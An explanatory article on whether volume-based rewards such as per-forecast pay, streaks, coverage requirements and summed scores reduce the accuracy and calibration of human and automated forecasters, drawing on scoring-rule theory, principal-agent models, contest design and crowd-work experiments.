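# Volume-based rewards and the accuracy and calibration of forecasting agents

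## What volume rewards, accuracy and calibration are

A forecasting agent is a person or program that states probabilities for events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, such as a 70% chance that a bill passes by June or a 5% chance that a bank fails. Many platforms and companies that want such forecasts reward quantity in some form, such as the number of forecasts, days of unbroken activity, the share of questions answered, or the amount of money traded. A volume-based reward is any reward that grows with the amount of forecasting done, regardless of the forecasts' quality.

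The question is whether volume-based rewards make forecasts less accurate, less well calibrated, or both. Sponsors reasonably want volume, because a question nobody answers yields no forecast and a forecaster's skill shows only over many questions. But an agent with a fixed amount of time or computation has less of it for each question as the number of questions grows.

Suppose a research firm runs two copies of the same automated forecaster and gives each copy 100 yes-or-no questions. It pays the operator $1 per forecast for one copy and by score for the other. The score payment on each question is $10 × (0.25 − e), where e is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with Yes counting as 1 and No as 0. Under the score payment, a forecast of 50% earns nothing, since e is 0.25 either way, while a forecast of 0% or 100% earns $2.50 if right and loses $7.50 if wrong.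 Under the flat payment, the operator collects $100 whether the program reads the news for an hour before each answer or prints "50%" a hundred times. The payment matters because people choose, tune or train programs to earn more.

### Five ways to reward volume

A flat payment per forecast, like the firm's $1, is the purest volume reward. Each forecast adds the same amount, regardless of the probability the agent states.

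A streak or minimum-activity condition rewards forecasters for reaching a threshold. On Manifold, a prediction market with play money, a user who makes at least one prediction a day earns 5 units of the site's currency on the first day, 10 on the next, and so on up to 25 a day. A second prediction on the same day adds nothing to the streak. In the forum post *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, one user reported a streak of around 400 days and said they had lately spent only a minute or two a day on the site. This anecdote doesn't show how good their predictions were.

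The blockchain project Olas runs software agents that trade on prediction markets, where a share pays out if an event happens, so its price works as a probability. *Olas Staking & Proof of Active Agent*, by Moscatiello, Minarsch and colleagues, sets out a reward scheme for these agents. A trading agent sends requests to a separate service, which searches recent news and asks a language model for a probability. A contract on the blockchain then checks whether the agent's count of requests has risen by a set amount within a set period. The paper describes the rewards as following "trader performance", but the contract counts requests and does not check whether the forecasts were right. Accuracy still matters to the operator because the agent wins or loses money on its trades.

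A coverage requirement ties the reward to the share of the questions, or of a question's open time, for which a forecaster has a forecast standing. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the forecasting platform's older tournament rules, which multiplied a function of the score by coverage. Participants had 50% coverage if they forecast half the questions on the day they opened, or all of them halfway through. For a given score, their claim on the prize money was half what it would have been with full coverage.

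Summing a score over questions rewards volume less visibly. Each forecast earns points for quality, but the total also depends on the number of forecasts. A forecaster who averages 10 points on 20 questions gets 200, while one who averages 3 points on 100 questions gets 300. The incentive to answer more questions depends largely on where the scale puts zero, because an unanswered question usually counts as zero. If an ordinary, unresearched forecast has a positive expected score, every question is worth entering. *Play Money And Reputation Systems* describes this as the purpose of a Metaculus points system that partly rewarded absolute accuracy, so that it was worth predicting even on a question nobody else had touched. If the score is a penalty that starts at zero and only grows, summing has the opposite effect, and a forecaster gets the best total by answering nothing.

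The remaining kind of reward pays for trading volume, the amount bought and sold on a market. It is the kind least related to forecasting, because a trader who buys a position and sells it back ten times produces a lot of volume but leaves the market's probability about where it was.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed averaging the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. In the form now common, for N questions with stated probabilities p and outcomes y (1 or 0):

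Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original version added the error for "rain" to the error for "no rain", so his scores are twice the modern ones.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, and higher scores are better. It differs from the Brier score mostly for probabilities near 0% or 100%. In an example from Metaculus, a forecast of 99.9% scores about 0.009 higher than a forecast of 99% if the event happens, and 2.3 lower if it does not. A forecast of 0% for something that happens scores minus infinity.

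Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster's expected score is best when the forecaster reports the true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. A forecaster who believes q and states p expects a squared error of

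q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and only the first term on the right depends on p. It vanishes when p equals q. Plausible-looking rules can fail this test. Metaculus gives the case of a rule that pays the probability placed on the actual outcome. Someone asked whether a fair die will show a six should say 17%, which has an expected payment of 0.72, but saying 5% raises it to 0.80.

A proper scoring rule determines only which number a forecaster should report once they have decided to answer a question. Volume rewards affect the separate choices of how many questions to answer and how much work to put into each.

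Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations, a condition that matters for nearly all the evidence on volume. Some questions are easier than others. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate b (the frequency with which events of that kind happen) has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. The expected score is 0.25 for coin-flip questions and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. If this forecaster answers 50 coin-flip questions and then 50 about the rarer events, the expected average falls from 0.25 to about 0.149 without any gain in insight. Forecasters who answer more questions nearly always answer different ones, so comparing the raw scores of frequent and infrequent forecasters can mislead in either direction.

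"Accuracy" can also mean the share of forecasts that landed on the correct side of 50%. Olas' *Agent Explorer*, a public statistics page, uses the word in roughly this sense, for the share of predictions that proved right, and reports it separately from the number of transactions. Paleka and colleagues advise against relying on this measure because it treats 51% and 99% the same, which gives forecasters no reason to state honest probabilities. Here "accuracy" means the Brier or log score, and "hit rate" means the share of correct forecasts.

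### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Evaluators commonly summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the forecasts into groups of similar probability, take the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its group. The result depends somewhat on where they draw the boundaries between groups.

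A calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals entering a conclave and 100 questions asking whether each will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners was elected rather than one in ten. But the informed forecasts have a better (lower) Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

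What the informed forecaster has is resolution, the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not. (A question also "resolves" when its outcome is settled, which is an unrelated use of the word.) The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how the two qualities combine in the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* defines the terms using groups of forecasts that state the same probability. Calibration error is the squared difference between each group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened, averaged over all forecasts. Resolution is the squared difference between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. It is zero when every group has the same frequency, which means the forecasts don't separate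 more likely events from less likely ones. Outcome uncertainty is ō(1 − ō), where ō is the overall frequency of Yes. It depends only on the questions, so no forecaster can change it.

The equation is exact when forecasts take a limited set of distinct values. Siegert notes that when an evaluator groups different forecasts together, such as 61%, 64% and 68%, the three terms may no longer add up to the Brier score. Other proper scores, including the log score, split into the same three parts but with different formulas.

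### One hundred questions, three forecasters

If 30 of the firm's 100 questions resolve Yes, outcome uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for everyone.

Forecaster A says 30% on every question. Forecaster B has done some research and sorts the questions into two groups. B says 10% on 60 of them, of which 6 happen, and 60% on the other 40, of which 24 happen. Forecaster C sorts the questions the same way but is overconfident, saying 0% on the 60 and 80% on the 40.

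| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (Murphy) | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.172 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Hit rate | 70% | 78% | 78% |
| Pay at $1 per forecast | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Pay by score | $40 | $100 | $78 |

B's resolution is 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.06, and since B is perfectly calibrated, its Brier score is 0 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.15. C has the same piles and therefore the same resolution, but its forecasts are off by 10 points on one pile and 20 on the other. This adds 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.022 to its Brier score, although B and C have the same hit rate.

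C is still more accurate than A by the Brier score, but less accurate by the log score. C gave 0% to six events that happened, so its average log score is minus infinity. Even if those forecasts are raised to 0.1%, the lowest that Metaculus accepts, C averages about −0.73 and A about −0.61. The same overconfidence can worsen a score slightly under one proper scoring rule and drastically under another, so whether researchers find that accuracy held up or fell may depend on the rule they used.

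The bottom row also contains a less obvious reward for volume. A earns only 40 cents a question but needs no research beyond knowing the base rate. If the firm has 300 such questions and A answers them all, A earns $120, more than B earns by spending the same time on 100.

If B hurries, it may stop reading and fall back on the base rate. It then becomes A, and its Brier score worsens from 0.15 to 0.21 while its calibration stays perfect. Alternatively, B may still sort the questions correctly but no longer stop to doubt its forecasts. It then becomes C, with the same resolution but worse calibration. Resolution and calibration can also worsen together. If B stops sorting and also misremembers the base rate as 20%, resolution drops to zero, calibration error rises to 0.01 and the Brier score is 0.22. A fall in accuracy and a fall in calibration are therefore separate findings, and a study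 that measured only calibration would miss the largest loss of information here, the step from B to A.

Resolution and calibration can move in opposite directions. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave several language models 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket and applied Murphy's decomposition to the answers of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Its forecasts on questions settled from mid-2025 on had worse resolution than those on questions settled by the end of 2024 (0.034 against 0.048), but better calibration error (0.012 against 0.023). The earlier questions may have been in its training data. The Brier score also improved, from 0.207 to 0.193, but only because the later questions had less outcome uncertainty. The margins of error overlap and the two sets of questions differ, so the shift may be partly chance. The experiment did not vary any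 reward, but it shows how an average score can improve while the forecasts separate events less well.

Zhu and Ebert, writing on the verification of weather forecasts, observe that statistical correction can in principle always restore calibration but cannot improve resolution. A client who has seen enough of C's record can recover B's forecasts exactly by reading every 0% as 10% and every 80% as 60%. Relabelling A's forecasts would not make them more informative, because they are all 30%.

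The correction needs a long record, which a high volume of forecasts can provide. If events given a 60% probability are independent and really do happen 60% of the time, the observed frequency over 40 of them will typically differ from 60% by about 8 percentage points through chance alone. Over 400 events, the typical difference is about 2.5 points.

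## What theory says about rewards for quantity

A forecaster decides whether to answer a question, how much work to put into it, and what probability to report. A reward can distort one of these decisions without affecting the other two, so a large part of the theory is about which decision a given payment affects.

### A flat payment, with and without a score

Suppose the payment for one forecast is

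payment = a + b × S

where a is a flat amount, S is a proper score (on a scale where higher is better) and b is the price of a point. If b is zero, as under the research firm's flat payment, there is no reason to lie, but no reason to be honest either, and research is a pure cost.

If b is above zero, the flat amount raises the payment for every possible report equally, so reporting the true belief still earns the highest expected payment. But a forecaster answers a question when the expected payment exceeds the cost of answering, so a larger flat amount leads the forecaster to also answer questions they know almost nothing about.

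The effect of a flat payment per question on research depends on whether the forecaster's time is limited. In the firm's example, research raised the score payment by 60 cents a question, from 40 cents to $1. If the firm adds a flat $1, a base-rate answer earns $1.40 and a researched answer earns $2, so research still adds 60 cents. An operator who can buy unlimited computation at a fixed price will therefore still pay for research whenever it costs less than 60 cents a question. A forecaster with limited hours and a long list of questions compares earnings per hour instead. With the score payment alone, research is worthwhile if a researched answer takes less than 2.5 times as long as a base-rate answer. With the flat dollar added, it must take less than about 1.4 times as long.

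Bonuses that depend on the reported number are more dangerous. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an agent whose report earns a proper score and can also win approval for an action the agent wants to take. The same conflict would arise if the firm tried to discourage 50% forecasts by paying an extra $1 for every forecast of at least 80% or at most 20%. Under the firm's score payment, misstating a belief by x costs an expected $10 × x². Someone who believes 60% loses 40 cents by saying 80% and collects a dollar. Even someone who believes 50% loses only 90 cents, so everyone with a belief between 20% and 80% does better by exaggerating.

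Lovén and Tarkoma show that a sponsor who expects exaggeration can still use a bar to sort agents, by setting it so that exaggerating costs an agent at the intended cutoff exactly what approval is worth. If the firm's bonus were 10 cents, a bar at 90% would be cleared by exactly the forecasters who believe the probability is at least 80%. The stated probabilities would still be wrong, because everyone whose belief is between 80% and 90% would say 90%.

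Proper scores also guarantee honesty only for forecasters who care about the expected payment and not its riskiness. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of a rule that pays 100 × (1 − squared error). A forecaster who believes 75% and reports it receives either 93.75 or 43.75, with an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% pays a certain 75, which a sufficiently cautious forecaster prefers. Under the form of risk aversion they model, adding the same sum to every outcome does not change preferences, so a flat fee has no effect on this shading towards 50%.

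### When quantity is easier to measure than care

The standard argument against paying for quantity comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991). *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* models a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. In one example, a factory worker is supposed to produce a lot of goods and make them well. If the employer can count the output but cannot easily judge its quality, a piece rate may raise the volume and lower the quality.

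In the simplest version, the worker can spend each hour on quantity or care, and how tiring the work is depends only on total hours. The employer sees a noisy measure of quantity and pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each measured unit. The worker will do both only if an extra hour of either earns the same. Care earns nothing because the employer cannot see it, so if the rate for quantity is positive, the worker spends every hour on quantity.

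Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the work is worthless without care, the best contract in this setting is a fixed wage, even for a worker who does not mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do some work without incentive pay and will divide it between tasks as the employer asks. This assumption fits a hobbyist on a forecasting site fairly well but fits a commercial operator badly, because an operator paid a fixed fee to run a program has a reason to run the cheapest version of it.

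The conclusion softens when the two tasks compete only partly. For a worker who does not mind risk, and who takes some care even without pay for it, their formula for the best rate reduces to

rate for quantity = B₁ − B₂ × d

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra unit of quantity, B₂ is the value of an extra unit of care, and d is the amount of care that each extra unit of quantity displaces. Suppose a unit of quantity is worth $1 and a unit of care $3. The best rate is then 40 cents per unit of quantity if d is 0.2, and zero if d is one third.

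The value of d can also be negative, which happens when doing more of one task makes the other easier. The employer should then pay more than $1. An hour spent reading about a coalition government may inform ten questions about it, and a forecaster who answers many questions gets more practice and feedback. In the model, volume rewards therefore help for some sets of questions and hurt for others, depending on the sign of d, which has to be determined from evidence.

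Forecasting also differs from the model's worst case because its quality can be measured once the questions resolve, so a sponsor can pay for both quantity and score. A larger number of forecasts also makes that measurement more reliable. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and that firms that use them often also monitor quality carefully. More generally, they find that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as competing activities become harder to measure. Paying for quantity is therefore riskier on questions that resolve in twenty years than on questions that resolve next week.

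Another of their remedies is to split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. A sponsor could pay one program per forecast to cover a long list of questions and pay a second forecaster a salary to study the few that matter most.

Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, dispute the prediction that unrewarded quality will suffer. According to a blog summary of their argument (*A New Approach to Multitask Agency Problems*, 2012), an employer who pays piece rates signals that they are good at monitoring in general, and workers may then take more care even over what the employer cannot easily measure. The argument depends on workers' beliefs about the employer, which a program does not have unless its operator does.

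### Ten hours of forecasting

A forecaster has ten hours to spend on questions. One minute's work on a question earns 13 points on average, and an hour's work earns 40. The points come from a log score that gives 0 to a 50% forecast and 100 to a certain, correct one. A calibrated forecaster averages about 13 points on forecasts of 71% and about 39 on forecasts of 85%.

| | 600 one-minute forecasts | 10 one-hour forecasts |
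|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 13 | 40 |
| Summed score | 7,800 | 400 |
| Sum of points above 13 | 0 | 270 |

The hasty forecaster wins by a factor of almost twenty if the ranking uses the sum of scores. The careful forecaster could not catch up even with perfect forecasts, because ten of them would earn only 1,000 points. The careful forecaster wins easily if the ranking uses the mean.

The hasty forecaster may deserve to win. On this scale, 100 points equal one bit, the information in the result of a fair coin flip. For a sponsor who knows nothing and cares equally about all 600 questions, the hasty forecaster supplies 78 bits and the careful one supplies four. But if the sponsor could have produced the quick forecasts from base rates for free, those forecasts add nothing, and only the points above 13 per question are worth paying for. The last row of the table applies that standard by setting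 the zero of the scale at a quick, competent forecast instead of a 50% forecast. This reverses the ranking even though the scores are still summed.

The length of the list also matters. On an endless list, a forecaster maximizing a summed score would never stop to research a question. Suppose instead that there are only 30 questions. A quick pass through all of them takes half an hour and earns 390 points. The remaining nine and a half hours are enough to research nine of the questions properly, which adds 9 × 27 = 243 points, for a total of 633. A forecaster who researched ten questions and left the other twenty blank would earn 400. On a short list, then, a summed score rewards answering every question quickly before researching any.

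### Choosing which questions to answer

The mean has its own defect, because a forecaster can improve it by answering fewer questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, work out which ones to avoid. Someone who knows an event's true probability q, and reports it, has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q). If the forecaster's average over N questions is s, answering one more changes the expected average by

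[q(1 − q) − s] / (N + 1)

Lower scores are better, so answering a question is expected to help only if its expected squared error, q(1 − q) for a true probability q, is below the forecaster's average score s. If s is 0.16, the two are equal at q = 20% and q = 80%. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability exactly can expect to gain by skipping every question where it lies between those figures. Forecasts between 40% and 60% worsen the average whichever way the question resolves, because the squared error is always above 0.4² = 0.16.

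Skipping some questions gives the forecaster a reason to skip more. Suppose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the forecaster now answers only questions below 20% or above 80%. The average Brier score on those questions is about 0.087. Once the forecaster's overall average approaches that figure, the range to skip widens from 20–80% to roughly 10–90%. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has an excellent record, but gives the sponsor no forecasts on the most uncertain questions.

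The problem remains if a platform scores forecasters relative to the crowd and then averages those scores. Suppose the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows that the event will not happen. A forecast of 0% improves on the crowd's squared error by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so this correct and useful forecast would lower such a forecaster's average.

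Summing the relative scores removes this reason to skip, because any expected improvement on the crowd now adds to the total. It also makes it profitable to answer without knowing anything. Suppose a platform scores a forecaster against the average Brier score of the n other participants, and the forecaster copies their mean forecast, m. For any outcome y,

average of (pᵢ − y)² = (m − y)² + average of (pᵢ − m)²

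The left side is the others' average score, and the first term on the right is the copier's score. The second term is the variance of the others' forecasts, which is never negative, so the copier beats their average by that amount however the question resolves. Suppose three people forecast 40%, 60% and 80%, and a fourth copies their mean of 60%. If the event happens, the copier scores 0.16 and the three average 0.187. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.36 and 0.387. The copier's advantage is 0.027 in both cases. Leaving the question blank earns nothing.

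The argument relies only on squared error being convex, which means the error of an average forecast is at most the average of the individual errors. It therefore holds for the mean but not the median. If three people say 10%, 10% and 90% and the event happens, a forecaster who copied the median gets a worse score than the three people's average score. The argument also requires comparing forecasters with the other participants' average score. If a platform instead compares them with the crowd forecast's score, a forecaster who copies the crowd gets exactly zero, the same as one who leaves the question blank.

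A copied forecast is as accurate and as well calibrated as the crowd, so measures of individual quality may not reveal a problem. But copying makes the crowd forecast slower to change. If ten people forecast 60% and one of them moves to 90% on fresh news, the mean rises to 63%. With thirty more people who have copied the 60% forecast and don't update it, the mean rises to only 60.75%. More favourably, Sempere and Lawsen also suggest that newcomers might start from the crowd forecast and adjust it slightly. These adjustments may improve the crowd forecast, and the newcomers may get better with practice.

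Coverage requirements can even distort the reported probability. The rule that Sempere and Lawsen examine averages a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open and multiplies it by coverage. In their example an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, which would close the question at once. Otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves No. A forecaster who says p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected score of

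0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

If the event happens, the question closes after those two weeks, so they count in full. If it does not, they count for 2/52. A forecaster who thinks the event has a 10% chance therefore does best by reporting 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or about 74%. The incentive to misreport comes from letting the weight depend on the outcome, not from coverage itself, so weighting the two weeks by the question's scheduled length in both cases makes honest reporting optimal again.

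### Ranked prizes and risk-taking

The incentives for honesty described so far assume that every point is worth the same amount of money. Contests usually pay more for the points that put someone at the top. Consider a prize proportional to the square of a total score S. From the definition of variance,

E[S²] = (E[S])² + Var(S)

where E is the expected value. The forecaster profits from a higher mean but also from a higher variance, and exaggeration buys variance, since extreme forecasts earn more when right and lose more when wrong. An honest strategy with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 60 yields an expected square of 13,600. An exaggerated one with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 90 yields 16,200.

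When the prize is proportional to the square of the total score, adding questions reduces what a forecaster gains from gambling relative to the accuracy lost. If the scores on N questions are independent, each with mean μ and variance v, the expected square of the total is N²μ² + Nv. With a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 60, variance accounts for 78% of the expected prize over ten questions but only 3.5% over a thousand. The reduction is smaller when outcomes are positively correlated.

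Rewarding forecasters by rank has a similar effect. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two people forecasting one event, which one thinks is 80% likely and the other 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that person thinks has a 20% chance. If the first instead claims more than 90%, they win whenever the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example, in which the true probability is 50% and three people forecast 50%, 90% and 10%, so the person who is exactly right cannot win.

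Contestants do act on this incentive. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 college basketball contest on the data-science site Kaggle, who built "a model of what the competitors are likely to submit" and chose the entry with the best chance of a prize. In Sempere and Lawsen's simulations of a five-question tournament with 30 other participants, a perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by answering honestly and 17.3% of the time by distorting two answers. The gain from distorting a single answer shrank considerably after about ten questions.

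*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that even long contests can reward misreporting when one forecaster is far ahead. Suppose the leader knows that each event has a favoured outcome with a 90% chance, while everyone else says 50%. By the Brier score, an honest leader beats the others if more than 70% of the favoured outcomes occur. A leader who says 70% has a worse expected score but wins if more than 60% occur. Understating confidence therefore gives the leader a better chance of finishing first, however many events there are. A forecaster who is behind has the opposite incentive and exaggerates.

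The result shows the direction of the incentive more than its size. With 32 such events, an honest leader already wins more than 99% of the time, so hedging adds almost nothing to the leader's chances. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will forecast almost honestly if both have a chance of winning and neither knows much about the other's forecasts.

Organizers who want one winner and honest forecasts can use a lottery. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without an element of chance makes honesty strictly the best policy. In their mechanism, forecaster i out of n wins the lottery on a single event with probability

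1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average R of the others)

where R is a proper score between 0 and 1. The forecaster's own report affects only Rᵢ, so maximizing the chance of winning means maximizing the expected score, which honesty does. For a contest with many events, the organizers run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, and contestants treat them as such, honesty remains optimal and the chance of selecting the most accurate forecaster approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

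The lottery may need many events to pick a good forecaster reliably. Frongillo and colleagues prove bounds showing that, with 100 forecasters, about 440,000 events are enough to give it a 95% chance of picking one whose mean squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best. If everyone reported honestly, picking the forecaster with the highest total score would need about 1,500. They propose another randomized mechanism that keeps reports close to beliefs and needs a number of events that grows only logarithmically with the number of forecasters. Organizers therefore have a legitimate reason to require forecasts on many events.

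Neither mechanism specifies how to score unanswered questions, because both are designed for entrants who answer every question. The lottery itself also rewards volume, because each entrant starts with a 1/n chance on every event. An operator who enters five copies of a mediocre program therefore starts with five such chances.

### Scoring rules designed to elicit effort

A proper scoring rule makes honest forecasts optimal, but its payments may be too small to motivate enough research. In *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, Osband (1989) considered a sponsor who wants honest forecasts and the right amount of learning but cannot check the forecaster's expertise or costs. He found that competition between forecasters was usually worth much more than contracts that lead forecasters to reveal their expertise.

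In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) formulate the effort question so that it can be answered exactly. The payment for each forecast must lie between fixed limits, say $0 and $1. The sponsor seeks the proper scoring rule that maximizes how much more a forecaster earns by doing the research than by reporting the prior, the probability that everyone starts from. Adding a flat amount to both payments does not change this difference. If the limits are binding, a flat payment weakens the incentive to do research, because money spent on participation is no longer available to reward it.

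The best rule for a single question is V-shaped. The expected payment is lowest when the forecaster's belief equals the prior, and it rises in a straight line as the belief moves away in either direction. With a prior of 50%, the rule amounts to paying $1 for naming the correct side and nothing otherwise. Research that moves the forecaster's belief from 50% to 70% then raises the expected payment from 50 to 70 cents, compared with 75 to 79 cents under the quadratic rule, $1 × (1 − squared error). With a prior of 10%, the V-shaped rule pays nine times as much for correctly answering "more likely than 10%" as for correctly answering "less likely", so without research both answers have the same expected payment.

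This recommendation weakens the incentive for calibration. Under a purely V-shaped rule, every report on the same side of the prior earns the same, so a forecaster who believes 60% loses nothing by saying 95%. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule makes honest reporting strictly better again. That incentive may be weak, so a sponsor who needs calibrated probabilities has a reason to mix in more.

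To use the V-shaped rule, a sponsor also has to know the prior. If the sponsor does not know it, the familiar rules look better. Li and colleagues show that the quadratic rule is within a constant factor of the best rule that does not use the prior, and *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds the quadratic and log rules optimal for eliciting research under different conditions. The V-shaped rule remains optimal for risk-averse forecasters in the yes-or-no case studied by Liu and Saona. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) shows that it need not be optimal when a forecaster gathers information over time.

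Li and colleagues find that paying a forecaster the sum of separate scores on many questions can be a poor use of a limited budget. Suppose one piece of research covers ten questions, all with a prior of 50%, and has a 10% chance of settling each. If the sponsor divides $1 equally among the questions, the research raises the expected payment by 5 cents. If the forecaster can instead choose one question after the research and stake the whole dollar on it, the gain is about 33 cents, because the research has a 65% chance of settling at least one question. The sponsor still receives a report on every question.

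*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) covers the case closest to volume rewards, in which the forecaster decides separately how hard to work on each question. Researching a question costs c and reveals the answer with probability p, and otherwise reveals nothing. For one question, the cheapest rule that makes research worthwhile pays 2c/p for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong one and c/p for "don't know". If research costs $1 and works half the time, these payments are $4, $0 and $2. A blind guess also earns $2 on average, so the forecaster gains nothing by guessing instead of answering "don't know".

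For a set of questions they recommend one of two rules, each of which comes within a constant factor of the best possible:

- If the forecaster will probably succeed on many questions, so that the total is fairly predictable, the sponsor should add the scores up to a cap and choose the questions with the most value per unit of cost.
- If the total is unpredictable, the sponsor should pay the full amount for reaching a threshold and nothing below it.

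In both cases the sponsor selects the questions in advance and limits the total payment. Hartline and colleagues also require that the final rule make honesty optimal, which an ordinary performance threshold does not. In effect, they advise the sponsor to decide how many questions are worth researching and then pay for that many, whereas an open-ended reward per forecast lets the forecaster decide the number.

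### What theory predicts for the five rewards

Nearly all these models assume that forecasters who do less research know it, so they rely on the prior and report it honestly if the score gives them a reason to. In the earlier example, this means the careful forecaster B can become A, who says 30% every time, but not C, who is overconfident. The models therefore predict that haste reduces resolution but does little harm to calibration. Whether hurried people and programs actually make vaguer forecasts, or only more careless ones, is an empirical question.

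| Reward | Calibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment per forecast | No incentive in either direction; honest reports are optimal if a proper score is added | Falls towards zero without a score; with one, falls if time is short and questions are plentiful |
| Streak or minimum activity | No incentive on the token forecasts, unless they also earn a score | Low on the token forecasts, little change elsewhere |
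| Coverage requirement combined with a score | Safe if the weights are fixed in advance; otherwise possibly large errors | Lower per forecast, but higher over the whole list if the alternative is a blank |
| Summed score | Safe if every point pays the same; distorted by prizes for rank | Lower per forecast on a long list; research pays once the list runs out |
| Trading volume | Errors up to the size the reward will cover | No gain from trades that carry no information |

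A streak does less harm than a payment per forecast because only the first forecast of the day counts towards it. But the forecaster has a reason to choose the easiest available question for that forecast, so forecasts made only to extend the streak may have good Brier scores but give the sponsor little information.

Trading differs from the other cases because a trader who misstates a probability loses money to someone else, which limits the error a reward can cause. If a market pays 2 cents for every dollar traded, a trader who values a share at 60 cents can profit by paying 61, since the expected loss is about 1.6 cents per dollar. At 62 cents, the expected loss is about 3.2 cents per dollar, which exceeds the reward. Larger errors would need a larger reward, and other traders profit by correcting them. However, a trader who buys and sells back at the same price loses only the fees, and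 can keep doing so profitably as long as the reward exceeds them.

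## Experiments on people paid or praised for quantity

According to the models, a forecaster in a hurry will resort to vague but honest probabilities. To test this directly, researchers could pay one group for each probability forecast and another by score, on the same questions, and compare the groups' accuracy and calibration. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) includes a forecasting task in which pay depended partly on the number of predictions. Researchers asked 500 people from the recruitment site Prolific to predict the results of experiments on cooperation. Participants received $2 plus a possible bonus for each prediction. The bonus was 50 cents if the squared error was among the smallest tenth, 15, 4 and 1 cents for the next three tenths respectively, and nothing otherwise.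 No prediction could lose money, and the average one earned about 7 cents, so participants could expect to earn more by making more predictions. But everyone was paid under the same scheme, so its effect on accuracy can't be determined from the data.

Most of the evidence on paying by count comes from crowd work. On sites like Amazon's Mechanical Turk, "requesters" post small tasks, such as labelling a picture, and anyone who qualifies can do them for a few cents each. A requester can reject poor work, which leaves the worker unpaid for that task and lowers their approval rating.

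### Three ways to pay for finding planets

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, compared three payment schemes on the same task. Workers looked through graphs of stars' brightness over time and drew boxes around the dips that appear when a planet passes in front of a star and dims it slightly. The researchers used 1,000 graphs and knew the right answers because 250 of them contained simulated planets.

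The researchers randomly assigned 356 workers to payment per graph, per box or per minute, and set the rates so that each scheme would pay roughly $4.80 an hour. Accuracy did not affect pay. Workers could stop at any time, with a limit of an hour or 200 graphs.

| | 3.31 cents per graph | 1.97 cents per box | 8 cents per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs per worker | 61 | 39 | 46 |
| Seconds per graph | 21 | 28 | 35 |
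| Boxes per graph | 1.38 | 1.90 | 1.35 |
| Boxes that marked a real dip | 66.0% | 63.5% | 71.3% |
| Real dips found | 45.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
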